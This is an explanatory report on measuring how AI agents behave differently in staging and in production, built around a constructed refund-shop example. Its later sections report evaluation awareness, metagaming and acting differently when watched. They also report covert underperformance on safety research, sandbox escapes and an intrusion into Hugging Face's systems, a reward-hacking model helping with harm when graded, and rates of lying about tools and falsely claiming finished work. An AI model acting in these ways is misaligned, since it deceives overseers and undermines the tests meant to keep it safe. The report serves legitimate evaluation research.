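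Repeated test cases cause the same problem in staging. If the 200 disputed staging runs came from only 20 written cases, each run ten times, they would reveal a lot about those 20 cases and little about disputes in general. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, handles such groups, or clusters, by adjusting the standard error, which measures how much an average typically varies from sample to sample. Let $x_{i,c}$ be the number of requests in run $i$ of cluster $c$, and let $\bar x$ be the mean over all $n$ runs. Then

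$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{1}{n^2} \sum_c \sum_i \sum_{j \neq i} (x_{i,c} - \bar x)(x_{j,c} - \bar x),$$

where SE is the ordinary standard error. The added term is positive when runs in the same cluster tend to be high or low together. In one reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller's adjusted standard error was 3.05 times the ordinary one. In another it was only 1.10 times. A threefold increase means that the data are worth about a ninth as many independent observations as they seem to be.

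Grouping runs by customer does not account for events that affect many customers at once, such as a courier's website failing for an afternoon. Bakshy and Eckles (2013), in *Uncertainty in Online Experiments with Dependent Data*, studied a similar problem at Facebook, where two observations could share a user, an advertisement or both. Accounting for shared users was often enough, but when the tested change had a real effect, they sometimes had to account for shared advertisements too. For the refund agent, the equivalent of a shared advertisement could be a courier or an hour of the day.

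### An interval for the request rate

The rate ratio is the canary rate divided by the staging rate, here $20/16 = 1.25$. The bootstrap estimates how much this ratio might vary by chance, using only the runs the shop already has. We assume each run has its own customer or test case.

1. Draw 200 runs at random from the 200 disputed staging runs, putting each one back before the next draw. Some runs will appear several times and others not at all.
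2. Draw 500 runs from the 500 disputed canary runs in the same way.
3. Divide the mean number of requests in the canary draw by the mean in the staging draw.
4. Repeat these steps 10,000 times and sort the resulting ratios.
5. Take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles as the ends of a 95% confidence interval.

If customers have several runs each, the shop should draw customers instead and keep all of a customer's runs together.

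Suppose the standard deviation, a measure of how widely runs vary, is 8 requests in staging and 12 in the canary stage. The interval then runs from about 1.15 to 1.36. Since it excludes 1, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The cause could still be either the environment or harder disputes that reweighting by task mix did not capture.

A quicker method treats requests as Poisson events, which occur independently at a constant rate. It needs only the total numbers of requests, 3,200 in staging and 10,000 in the canary stage:

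$$1.25 \times \exp\left(\pm 1.96 \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3200} + \tfrac{1}{10000}}\right),$$

or about 1.20 to 1.30. This interval is less than half as wide as the bootstrap one, and the extra precision is false. *Count data, rates, rate differences, and rate ratios in meta‐analysis* points out that in medical trials, one event may change the rate of later events in the same patient. The same is true of agents, since a failed request often leads to another request.

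The Poisson method assumes that the variance (the square of the standard deviation) equals the mean. In the canary runs the variance is 144 and the mean is 20, so the variance is 7.2 times what the method assumes. *Unjustified Poisson assumptions lead to overconfident estimates of the effective reproductive number*, a paper on epidemics, calls this multiple the variance inflation factor. The true standard error of the canary mean is $\sqrt{7.2}$, or about 2.7, times the Poisson estimate. With both groups taken into account, the shop's "95%" Poisson interval would contain the true ratio only about 63% of the time.

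### Rare events and broken rules

The constructed agent contacted the unapproved address-lookup site in 3 of 1,000 canary runs and in none of 1,000 staging runs. The usual approximations are unreliable with counts this small, so the shop can use Fisher's exact test. If the true rates are equal, each of the three contacts was equally likely to fall in either group, and the chance that all three fell in the canary group is about $\frac12 \times \frac12 \times \frac12 = \frac18$. The two-sided p-value is the chance of a result at least this uneven when the true rates are equal. It also includes the chance that all three fell in staging, so it is about 0.25. With no contacts in staging, the canary group would need six for the p-value to fall below 0.05.

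The zero in staging also doesn't show that the agent never contacts the site there. If the true rate is $p$, the chance of no contacts in $n$ runs is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives an upper limit of $p \approx 3/n$, known as the rule of three. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations. For 1,000 runs the upper limit is 0.3%, which is also the rate in the canary stage. Lowering the limit to 0.03% would take 10,000 runs without a contact.

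The canary rate is itself uncertain. For 3 contacts in 1,000 runs, the exact 95% confidence interval is 0.06% to 0.87%, or about 12 to 175 contacts a day at the shop's full volume of 20,000 runs.

The shop needs a significance test to tell whether a rate has changed, but not to establish that its agent broke a rule. With a p-value of 0.25, it cannot tell whether contacts with the unapproved site are more common in production than in staging. But the traces show that the agent contacted the site in three runs, and if the agent is allowed to contact only four approved services, each of those runs broke the rule.

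An apparent breach does need to be confirmed. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026), in *Identical Runs, Different Results*, had agents improve a program that predicts flight delays, then used software to search the finished programs for violations of the task's data rules. When they read the flagged programs, they cleared seven, four because the software had misread the code.

Their study also shows why breaches need a separate count. In its main experiment, 10 of 312 runs broke the data rules, including the seven with the highest scores. Yet removing those ten hardly changed the spread between the average scores of the different set-ups, so someone comparing only the averages would have had no sign that anything was wrong. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did use a test to compare failure rates. A larger model failed to produce a usable, rule-abiding program in 12 of 156 runs and a smaller one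 in 6 of 156. Fisher's test gave a p-value of 0.22, and they concluded that this was too little evidence to call the larger model less reliable.

### How many runs to collect

The shop should decide how many runs it needs before it starts, based on the smallest change it would want to know about. Suppose the constructed agent hands 1% of staging runs to a member of staff, and the shop wants to detect a rise to 2% in production. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm if nothing has changed, and wants an 80% chance, called the power, of detecting the rise if it is real. The number of runs in each group is approximately

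$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times \frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_2-p_1)^2},$$

where $p_1 = 0.01$ and $p_2 = 0.02$. The two numbers in the first bracket come from the 5% and 80% targets. The answer is about 2,300 runs in each group, which would take the canary stage a little over two days. With only 1,000 runs in each, the shop would have about a 45% chance of noticing that hand-offs had doubled. Rarer events need far more runs, and detecting a rise from 0.1% to 0.2% would take about 23,500 in each group.

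For averages, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka use the approximation

$$n = \frac{16 \times \text{sd}^2}{\text{gap}^2}$$

for each group, with the same 5% and 80% targets. Averaging the variances of the disputed staging and canary runs gives 104, so detecting a gap of four requests takes about 104 disputed runs in each group. The shop has enough. A gap of one request would take 1,664, because halving the gap quadruples the number of runs.

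A comparison based on only a few runs can easily favour the wrong agent. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared two agents on the same model using three runs of each, the weaker agent came out ahead between 28% and 44% of the time. They estimate that telling the agents apart would take roughly 39 to 113 runs of each, but caution that they picked the widest gaps after seeing the data. Smaller gaps would take more runs to detect.

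If both environments can run the same tasks, the shop can learn more from each run by comparing results task by task, which removes the variation caused by some tasks being harder than others. By Miller's formula, this halves the variance of the difference when the two sets of scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.5. The shop can't do this directly with live canary runs, because staging never received the same customers' requests.

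### Too many measures, too many looks

A shop that compares requests, retries, destinations and permissions for each kind of refund can easily end up with 20 measures. If it tests each at the 5% level, and the measures are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 0.64.$$

Real measures overlap (an extra retry is also an extra request), so the chance is usually lower than 64%, but still well above 5%.

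The simplest remedy is to choose a few primary measures before the canary stage and treat surprising results in other measures as leads to check on new runs. For the refund agent, the primary measures might be requests per disputed refund, the share of failures followed by a retry, and the share of runs handed to staff. The shop should investigate every duplicate payment and unapproved contact, so these do not belong on the list.

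A shop that wants to test all 20 measures can use a stricter threshold. Holm's method keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5%. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/20, the next with 0.05/19 and so on, stopping at the first failure. Controlling the false-discovery rate is less strict, since it limits the expected share of alarms that are false. The usual way to do this is the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest $k$ for which

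$$p_{(k)} \leq \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05.$$

The $k$ measures with the smallest p-values then count as alarms. Suppose the shop's five smallest p-values are 0.001, 0.004, 0.007, 0.02 and 0.04, and the rest are above 0.05. Testing each measure at 5% gives five alarms, Benjamini-Hochberg gives three and Holm gives one. *evalci* (2026), a free software library for comparing language models, includes corrections for multiple comparisons as well as clustered and paired standard errors.

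Checking one measure repeatedly as data arrive also produces false alarms. If the shop tests at the 5% level at each of ten evenly spaced looks, its chance of a false alarm is about 19%. That is less than the 40% for ten independent tests, because each look reuses the data from earlier ones. The textbook chapter *Sequential Analysis* gives 14.2% for five looks and 37.4% for a hundred. One remedy is to fix the number of looks in advance and lower the threshold. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson showed that a threshold of 1.07% at each of ten looks keeps the overall false-alarm rate at 5%.

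Engineers watching a canary stage rarely keep to ten looks, so they may prefer a sequential test, which remains valid however often they check. *Rapid Regression Detection in Software Deployments through Sequential Testing* (Lindon, Sanden and Shirikian, 2022) describes one developed at Netflix after developers were found to be repeating tests meant for a single use. The method draws a band of uncertainty around the whole distribution of a measure for each software version. If the versions are the same, the chance of the bands ever separating is at most a chosen level, such as 5%. In one case, the method took about 11 seconds to detect a bug that stopped programmes from playing, while the earlier method would have taken half an hour or more.

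The refund shop could not expect results that quickly, because it has far fewer observations and the wider bands require a larger difference. With 1,000 runs in each group, the formula from Lindon and colleagues gives bands that separate only if the share of runs above some number of requests differs by about 18 percentage points. A version of the test that allows only one look at the data requires a difference of about 9 points.

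*Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (Lindon and Malek, 2020) offers a sequential test for event counts that suits two versions running side by side. If the new version of the refund agent handles 5% of live work and hands runs to staff as often as the old version, about 5% of hand-offs should come from it, however busy the day is. After each hand-off, the test updates the odds in favour of a difference. If there is no difference, the chance that these odds ever reach 20 to 1 is at most 5%, so the shop can stop the test as soon as they do. Suppose 8 of the first 40 hand-offs came from the new version, instead of the expected 2. If the shop started by treating every possible share as equally plausible, the odds would be about 42 to 1. This would be evidence of a regression from the old version, not of divergence between staging and production.

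### Differences too small to matter

With enough data, even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. Suppose the constructed shop had 100,000 simple refunds in each group, with a standard deviation of 3 requests. A gap of 0.03 requests per run would be significant at the 5% level, but at full production it would add only 300 requests a day to about 260,000. In the flight-delay study, the larger model's advantage was 7.1 standard errors from zero, so it was almost certainly real. But it was smaller than the typical variation between identical runs, and comparing one run of each model would have favoured the smaller model 28% of the time.

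The opposite mistake is to treat a non-significant result as proof that nothing has changed. The test may have had too few runs to detect a change. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) cites a finding that about 38% of articles with non-significant results in one psychology journal made this mistake. An equivalence test can show that a difference is smaller than a margin fixed in advance, though no test can show that it is exactly zero.

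The procedure consists of two one-sided tests. If $\Delta$ is the true difference between production and staging and $\delta$ is the margin, the shop tries to reject both

$$\Delta \leq -\delta \quad \text{and} \quad \Delta \geq \delta.$$

If the shop can reject both null hypotheses at the 5% level, it concludes that the difference lies within the margin. This is the same as checking that the whole 90% confidence interval falls between $-\delta$ and $\delta$. A shop that worries only about extra requests needs only the second test.

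For simple refunds, the hypothetical shop sets a margin of half a request per run. At full production, a difference that size would add 5,000 requests a day, which its systems can handle. The average is 6 requests per run in both settings, based on 800 staging runs and 500 canary runs. With a standard deviation of 3, the 90% interval for the difference is about −0.3 to 0.3. This is within the margin, so the shop can call the two rates equivalent. Each measure has four possible outcomes, depending on whether its interval falls within its margin and whether the difference is significant.

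| Constructed measure | Canary minus staging | 90% interval | Margin | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per simple refund | 0 | −0.3 to 0.3 | 0.5 | Equivalent |
| Requests per disputed refund | 4 | 2.7 to 5.3 | 1 | Different |
| Requests per simple refund, with 100,000 runs in each group | 0.03 | 0.01 to 0.05 | 0.5 | Different, but too little to matter |
| Share of runs handed to staff (1.0% in staging, 1.4% in canary) | 0.4 points | −0.4 to 1.2 points | 0.5 points | Undetermined |

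The hand-offs need more runs. Reporting "no significant difference" would be accurate, but a reader could easily take it to mean the rates were the same.

A company has to choose the margin before it sees the results, because afterwards it could pick one wide enough to contain the interval. Where theory and practice set no limit, Lakens suggests using the smallest effect that the study has enough power to detect. This would be a poor rule for a rollout, because the fewer tests a company ran, the larger the difference it could ignore. A margin based on cost or capacity avoids this problem, but a narrow margin requires many runs. For 80% power when the true difference is zero, a margin of half a standard deviation requires 70 runs in each group, and a margin of a tenth of a standard deviation requires 1,713.

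Even when the averages are equivalent, a few runs in production can make far more requests than any in staging. Lindon and colleagues extend the margin to the whole distribution, so a canary test can end once it has ruled out a difference larger than a chosen tolerance at every point. With a tolerance of five percentage points, their formula gives about 14,000 runs in each group, even if the data are checked only once. At 1,000 canary runs a day, the example shop would need two weeks to collect them.

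## Agents that recognise a test

More runs make the estimate of an agent's staging behaviour more precise, but they can't correct for an agent that acts differently because it recognises staging as a test. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition, stated or not, that it is in a test. When OpenAI compared six of its models in a safety test and in real use, all six did worse in the test, although the usual worry is that evaluation awareness makes agents look safer than they are.

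### Recognising a test, saying so and acting on it

Researchers need separate evidence for whether a model can recognise a test, whether its output mentions this, and whether it then behaves differently.

Models can recognise tests from details that don't fit. OpenAI's examples are inconsistent tool responses, synthetic data and obstacles that seem designed to provoke a particular behaviour. It adds that an environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. In the constructed shop's staging system, the clue might be fifty customers who all live on one street. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness*, a study of open-weight models (those anyone can download), found that awareness depended on the plausibility of the task rather than the realism of the scenario. If that holds for the refund agent, a claim for £5,000 on a kettle could reveal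 the test even in a perfect copy of the production system.

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and researchers often measure awareness by counting how often this text mentions a test. Hobbhahn (2025), in *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, recalls that his organisation, Apollo Research, first saw such unprompted remarks from Claude Sonnet 3.7, in perhaps 1% or 2% of cases. Newer models make them more often. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on OpenAI's safety documentation, quotes the company as saying it found more signs of awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, released two months earlier.

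A model can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, a 2026 review, cites a case in which Anthropic's Mythos model acted on its awareness of being tested but left no trace of this in its written reasoning. Kumari writes in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic accepts in its 2026 risk report that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

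A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. The LessWrong user cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, calls this consistency "evaluation invariance" and points out that Anthropic asks for it in its written principles for its Claude models. An invariant agent could remark on the fake customers in every staging run, and its behaviour there would still accurately predict how it will handle real ones.

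A model can also behave differently in test and production without recognising the test. *A Framework for Eval Awareness* calls this evaluation-deployment mismatch. In its example, a model designs a company's security systems in a test, believing the work is real. Its developer then deploys it in a setting that the test did not represent.

In July 2026, OpenAI's models got round the controls isolating a cybersecurity evaluation from the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI reported that the models' tendency to attack infrastructure in such evaluations fell more than 100-fold under the system prompt and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses in production, according to IT-Online's *When AI goes rogue, the right words matter* (2026). The original evaluation had neither, and this difference in set-up could explain the fall even if the models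 never recognised a test. The constructed shop should therefore compare configuration fingerprints before it concludes that its agent has recognised staging.

### Metagaming

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, OpenAI, 2026) uses "metagaming" to mean a model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the story of its task. The word comes from tabletop games, where it means using knowledge from outside the game to choose a move. The constructed refund agent is metagaming if it checks the courier's record because "a hidden grader may read this log", but not if it checks because the refund procedure requires it.

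Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness because a model can metagame without having a view on whether it is in a test. An agent that obeys a rule only because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming, even in production. The model can also be wrong about what earns a good grade. Schoen and Nitishinskaya give the example of a test in which the right response is to refuse dangerous instructions. A model may recognise that the test is about its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) but wrongly conclude that the grader rewards following every instruction.

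They traced metagaming through part of the training of o3, an earlier OpenAI model. This training used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and focused on the model's abilities. It included no alignment tasks, but in alignment tests the share of cases in which the model said it was in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. In ability tests that share stayed at zero, but metagaming in general increased in both kinds of test. A researcher who searched only for remarks such as "this is an alignment test" would have missed much of the change.

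Later training made the reasoning harder to interpret. In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9% of cases to 2.7% by the time OpenAI released o3, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for the right reasons or to leave its reasoning about graders unstated.

Metagaming can make an agent's behaviour differ between parts of production, as well as between production and tests. An agent that behaves well only where it believes someone is monitoring it will behave worse in the parts of production that seem unmonitored. The constructed refund agent might follow every rule when it uses the payment service, which returns a log number, but skip some when it uses a tool described as storing no data.

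### Six models that did worse in the test

*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) is OpenAI's comparison of tests with real use. Hsu and Arnesen studied agents that had to decide how to respond to a warning, restriction or obstacle during a long task. They define the eval-production gap as the difference between a model's performance in an evaluation and its performance on production decisions that test a comparable distinction. The evaluation was called "respecting warnings", and the production decisions came from de-identified records of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

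All six models had success rates 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points lower in the evaluation than in production, according to the news site Infobae. References to being in a test appeared in the models' written reasoning in 57.0% to 83.7% of evaluation cases, depending on the model, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of production cases.

Hsu and Arnesen attribute this to the models often misjudging what the evaluation was testing. Overall, 46.1% of attempts succeeded. The success rate was 61.3% when the model correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, and 22.8% when it inferred that the test was about resisting prompt injection. Prompt injection is an attack that hides malicious instructions in material the agent reads, and an agent that expects one may well dismiss a genuine warning as a trick. In the constructed shop, the warning could be a note on an order: "Do not refund, courier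 investigation open." An agent that thinks staging is a test of whether it obeys such notes will stop, while one that thinks it is a test of whether it resists planted text may ignore the note and issue the refund.

The two researchers then varied what they told the models. Telling them they were in an evaluation did not significantly change their success rate. Telling them the correct objective raised it substantially, and telling them an incorrect one lowered it substantially. The models that most often stated a wrong objective also had the largest gaps between evaluation and production.

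### How well the explanation holds up

The researchers acknowledge that the evaluation cases only approximately match real ones. OpenAI designs its evaluations to bring out known misbehaviour, whereas a warning in ordinary coding work may be easy to obey. Some of the gap could therefore come from the evaluation cases being harder, just as the constructed shop's extra requests came partly from a larger share of disputes. Difficulty alone would not obviously explain why the gap was more than three times as large for one model as for another, or why it was largest for the models that misread the test most, although harder cases might worsen some models' behaviour more than others'.

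The difference between 61.3% and 22.8% is a correlation, and differences between the cases could explain it. A warning in an odd place, such as a comment in a downloaded file, looks more like an injection and is also easier to dismiss. The intervention addresses this objection because the researchers changed the stated objective directly. But telling a model that a test measures whether it respects warnings comes close to telling it to respect them, so the improvement may be partly obedience to a hint. The experiment therefore shows that a stated objective can change behaviour, but not how much of the original gap came from wrong guesses.

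By a rough estimate from the published figures, overall success in the evaluation would have risen by 15.2 points, from 46.1% to 61.3%, if agents had always succeeded as often as they did when they inferred the right objective. That is more than the smallest gap between evaluation and production (10.2 points) and less than half of the largest (37.4). The estimate pools all six models, and those with the largest gaps would probably gain more than the average because they made more wrong guesses about the objective. Even so, wrong guesses are unlikely to explain the whole gap for every model.

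Written reasoning is also an imperfect record of what a model has inferred. In November 2026, OpenAI disclosed that GPT-6 Astra had been underperforming on safety research. On otherwise matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the hidden grading items when the task was presented as safety research and about 16% when it was presented as capabilities work. *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes the company as saying that in most of the sessions where researchers first noticed the problem, the model's reasoning contained no obvious decision to underperform. The cause may be unrelated to evaluation awareness. But if a model can change its behaviour this much without stating a reason, a model may have recognised the test in some of the attempts that Hsu and Arnesen counted as unaware.

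Counts of stated awareness also depend heavily on where researchers look. Schoen and Nitishinskaya confirmed metagaming in about 0.01% of sampled internal Codex conversations at OpenAI and about 0.03% of sampled ChatGPT turns in production. Hsu and Arnesen's lowest production figure, 4.6%, is more than a hundred times higher. The models were probably different, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya sampled general traffic and counted only human-confirmed cases. Hsu and Arnesen looked at moments when a warning stood in the agent's way, which is when real work most resembles a test. A company that measured awareness across all its production runs could easily miss it in the few decisions that matter.

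Six models are a small sample, and because one company trained them all, they may share habits that other companies' models lack. The production data also came from a single product. The constructed shop therefore has no reason to assume that its refund agent, perhaps built on another company's model, would show a gap of the same size or in the same direction. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* provides some independent support for the idea that the supposed purpose of a test matters. It examined Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, which complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of instruction-following than when it described a test of the model's boundaries. The study did not compare a test with production.

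Even so, the evaluation remained useful for ranking models, although it underestimated how often each would respect a warning.

### Evidence that models behave better when watched

The more familiar worry is that a model recognises a test, behaves well during it and misbehaves later. There is experimental evidence that models behave better when they recognise a test. Hobbhahn reports that removing a model's awareness of a test increased covert harmful behaviour and adding awareness reduced it. Schoen and Nitishinskaya cite earlier work in which o3's remarks about being in an alignment test causally influenced how often it misbehaved.

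Models might also hide what they can do. According to Kumari, Anthropic's risk report warns that a model could deliberately score badly on a test of dangerous abilities, either on human instructions or by its own choice. It also warns that a misaligned model might do so to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces. Developers would then release an agent that was more capable in production than in any test.

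In other experiments, by contrast, a model behaved worse when it believed someone was scoring it. The blog post *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic's researchers deliberately trained a version of Claude on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The resulting model, which they called Hacker Opus, still refused to help an ordinary user with a terrorist plot or to escape onto the internet. It agreed to do such things when a prompt said that its work would be graded and a grader was clearly visible.

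Schoen and Nitishinskaya got mixed results even within one model family. They used steering, which adjusts a model's internal activity while it runs, to push o3 and an earlier version of it towards treating a scenario as a test or as real use. Depending on the test, this made the models behave better or worse, and sometimes pushing in either direction removed the misbehaviour. They concluded that the difference between a test and real use was probably the wrong concept for explaining these models' behaviour.

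Most of these results can be explained if a model that reasons about a grader does whatever it expects the grader to reward, though no single study has tested this explanation across all of them. When a test is obviously about deception, the model will usually guess correctly and behave better than it otherwise would. It will behave worse if the test is ambiguous or if training has taught it that graders reward cheating.

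The two bodies of evidence also measure different things. Experiments that add or remove a model's awareness of being tested show how that awareness changes its behaviour within a test, but not how it behaves in production, where warnings, tools and users also differ. Hsu and Arnesen compared a test with production, but could not hold everything else constant. A developer who wants to know whether a particular agent behaves better or worse in staging than in production needs both kinds of measurement for that agent.

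### The dispute over Claude Mythos 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November 2026. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as one underlying model, with stronger safeguards in the Fable version. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that both voiced suspicion that they were in a test more often than any other recent Claude model. Anthropic said this made their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

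Three days after the release, cheema criticised the system card, Anthropic's report on its safety tests. According to cheema, the card gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect that evaluation awareness had on the model's behaviour. The card reports that Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or higher for evaluation awareness, on a scale of 1 to 10, in 43% of automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

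An investigator examined the model's internal activity, and a judge then scored each transcript. The 43% counts only transcripts that scored 6 or higher, meaning that the evidence connected the model's awareness of the test to a concrete choice it made. Transcripts in which the model recognised the test but did nothing about it scored 5 or lower. The model may have recognised the test in more than 43% of transcripts, and cheema complains that confusing wording and incomplete results leave the true share unclear.

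A short calculation shows why the missing figure matters. Let $a$ be the share of test runs in which awareness affects a choice, and let $d$ be the average change it makes to the rate of misbehaviour in those runs. The test's error from awareness is then

$$\text{measured rate} - \text{rate without awareness} = a \times d.$$

If $a$ is 0.43 and awareness changes misbehaviour by 10 percentage points in the affected runs, the test result is off by 4.3 points: too low if awareness reduces misbehaviour, too high if it increases it. Anthropic published a figure for $a$, but without $d$ a reader can't tell whether to adjust the results up or down.

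In another test, Anthropic ran its models through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox. A model could solve most of them only by escaping, and Anthropic recorded how often each model used credentials or files from outside the sandbox.

| Model | Audit transcripts scoring 6 or higher for awareness | Scenarios in which it used outside credentials or files |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5.1 | 35% | 21% |
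| Opus 5.5 | 36% | 3.3% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 43% | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2's low figure could mean that it respects boundaries, or that it recognised an artificial sandbox and behaved accordingly. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness rate, yet one went outside the sandbox about six times as often as the other. The awareness rate is evidently a poor guide to behaviour, although the two columns come from different tests and awareness rates may have been different in the sandbox.

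Help Net Security reports that, besides these tests, Anthropic's assessment of the model drew on monitoring during training, transcripts of internal use, external testing and research into the model's internal workings. Internal use is less affected by test recognition because it is real work. Still, cheema's request is reasonable, because Hsu and Arnesen's study shows that a developer can measure at least part of the effect.

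### Looking for differences in both directions

A developer who expects agents to behave better in tests may look only for misbehaviour that increases in production. That search would have found nothing in Hsu and Arnesen's data, although the evaluation was wrong by as much as 37.4 points. The constructed shop may need only a one-sided test for request counts, but it needs a two-sided interval to measure whether its agent obeys rules and warnings.

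The shop can also check how much the supposed purpose of a test affects its agent's behaviour. In the constructed example, its developers write 200 staging cases in which an order has a note forbidding a refund. They run every case four times, changing only one sentence of the prompt.

| Sentence added to the prompt (constructed example) | Runs in which the agent obeyed the note |
|---|---|
| None | 70% |
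| "This is an evaluation." | 71% |
| "This evaluation tests whether you respect notes on orders." | 90% |
| "This evaluation tests whether you resist planted instructions." | 45% |

In the canary stage, the agent obeys such notes 85% of the time. The spread from 45% to 90% shows that its staging behaviour depends heavily on what it guesses the test is about, so wrong guesses could explain why it does worse in staging. If all four figures had been close to 70%, the developers would have had more reason to look for a mismatch in the tasks or the set-up. Only the runs with no added sentence belong in the comparison with production, since the other three sets of runs use prompts that no customer's request would produce.

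An average can hide these effects. If awareness made half of the staging runs 20 points more likely to obey a note and the other half 20 points less likely, the overall rate would match production. A new version of the agent or a reworded test could then change the balance of guesses and end the match. When the agent's reasoning states an objective, the shop should report results separately for each objective, as Hsu and Arnesen did.

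Developers can also try to make tests harder to recognise. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*, a survey, lists three approaches: making test environments more realistic, keeping information about tests out of the model's training, and suppressing awareness directly. A company that rents its model from a provider can usually use only the first. Suppression also has the drawback of treating awareness as a single quantity, when a model's guess about a test's purpose may matter more than whether it recognises the test. Real inputs give fewer clues than invented ones. In OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, models that continued recorded production conversations showed awareness at rates close to those in production.

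## Replaying production work before release

Replay means running an agent again from a recorded production context, with its live tools replaced or restricted. Each run starts from a real customer's request, so the inputs are realistic and the mix of tasks is roughly the same as in production.

The constructed refund shop could have used replay before its canary stage. An older version of the agent was handling live refunds and leaving traces while the developers prepared the new one. If half of those refunds were disputes, as in the canary stage, replaying a random sample of 1,000 would have given a forecast of about 11 requests per run instead of 8, even with the same stand-in services. If the stand-ins had also failed as often as the live services, the forecast might have come close to the actual figure of 13.

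Developers can give the same stored request to several versions of an agent, or to one version fifty times, and then compare versions request by request. A shadow run also uses real requests, but the agent has to handle each one as it arrives.

### From old conversations to a forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, OpenAI's researchers used replay to forecast how often a new model would misbehave after release. Their method has five steps:

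1. **Sample real conversations.** They pick user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. They keep each conversation up to and including that message and delete the rest.
2. **Generate the next response.** The candidate model continues each conversation in a setting that resembles production.
3. **Audit the responses.** Software searches them for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
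4. **Freeze the forecasts.** For each kind of misbehaviour, the researchers fix the instructions for a grader, which is another language model. The share of responses that the grader flags is the forecast.
5. **Check the forecasts after release.** They apply the same graders to real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

Using the same graders before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can hide errors in the graders. A grader that missed half of all lies would do so both times, so the forecast could look accurate even though both rates were too low. Some graders also rely on the model's written reasoning to detect deception. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to include incriminating information in its reasoning.

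The researchers generated only one response per conversation, because generating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts in preliminary experiments. For the constructed refund agent, one response could include a dozen tool calls. But if the agent asked the customer a question, the replay would have to stop or use a simulated customer, since the real customer had been talking to a different version of the agent.

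### How well the forecasts predicted changes

The study covered about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from the deployments of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 between August 2025 and March 2026. The researchers tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour, from disallowed sexual content to lying about what a tool had returned. For the main test, GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts before the model's release in March. They then improved their method and registered final forecasts in April, after the release but before anyone on the team had seen the production results. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

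Replay correctly predicted whether a behaviour would become more or less common in 84% of cases where its production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. For nine kinds of disallowed content, the researchers could also compare replay with "challenging prompts", a set of real prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. Thirteen changes in these categories were large enough to count. Replay predicted the direction of 12 of them (92%), while the challenging prompts predicted 7 (54%).

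The gap between 92% for replay and 54% for the challenging prompts is partly due to extremism. Three of the challenging prompts' six failures were in this category, where they had drawn no unsafe responses from any of the models and so could not show a change. Without extremism, replay was right in 9 of 10 cases and the challenging prompts in 7. The gap also narrowed when the researchers included smaller changes, with replay right in 20 of 27 cases and the prompts in 16.

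Predicting the actual rates was harder. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 6.7. Some forecasts for GPT-5.4 were off by much more.

| Behaviour, per 100,000 responses | GPT-5.2 in production | Replay forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in production |
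|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Helping with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Claiming to have finished work it had not | 256.0 | 281.2 | 259.1 |
| Stating facts that its own reasoning treated as untrue | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

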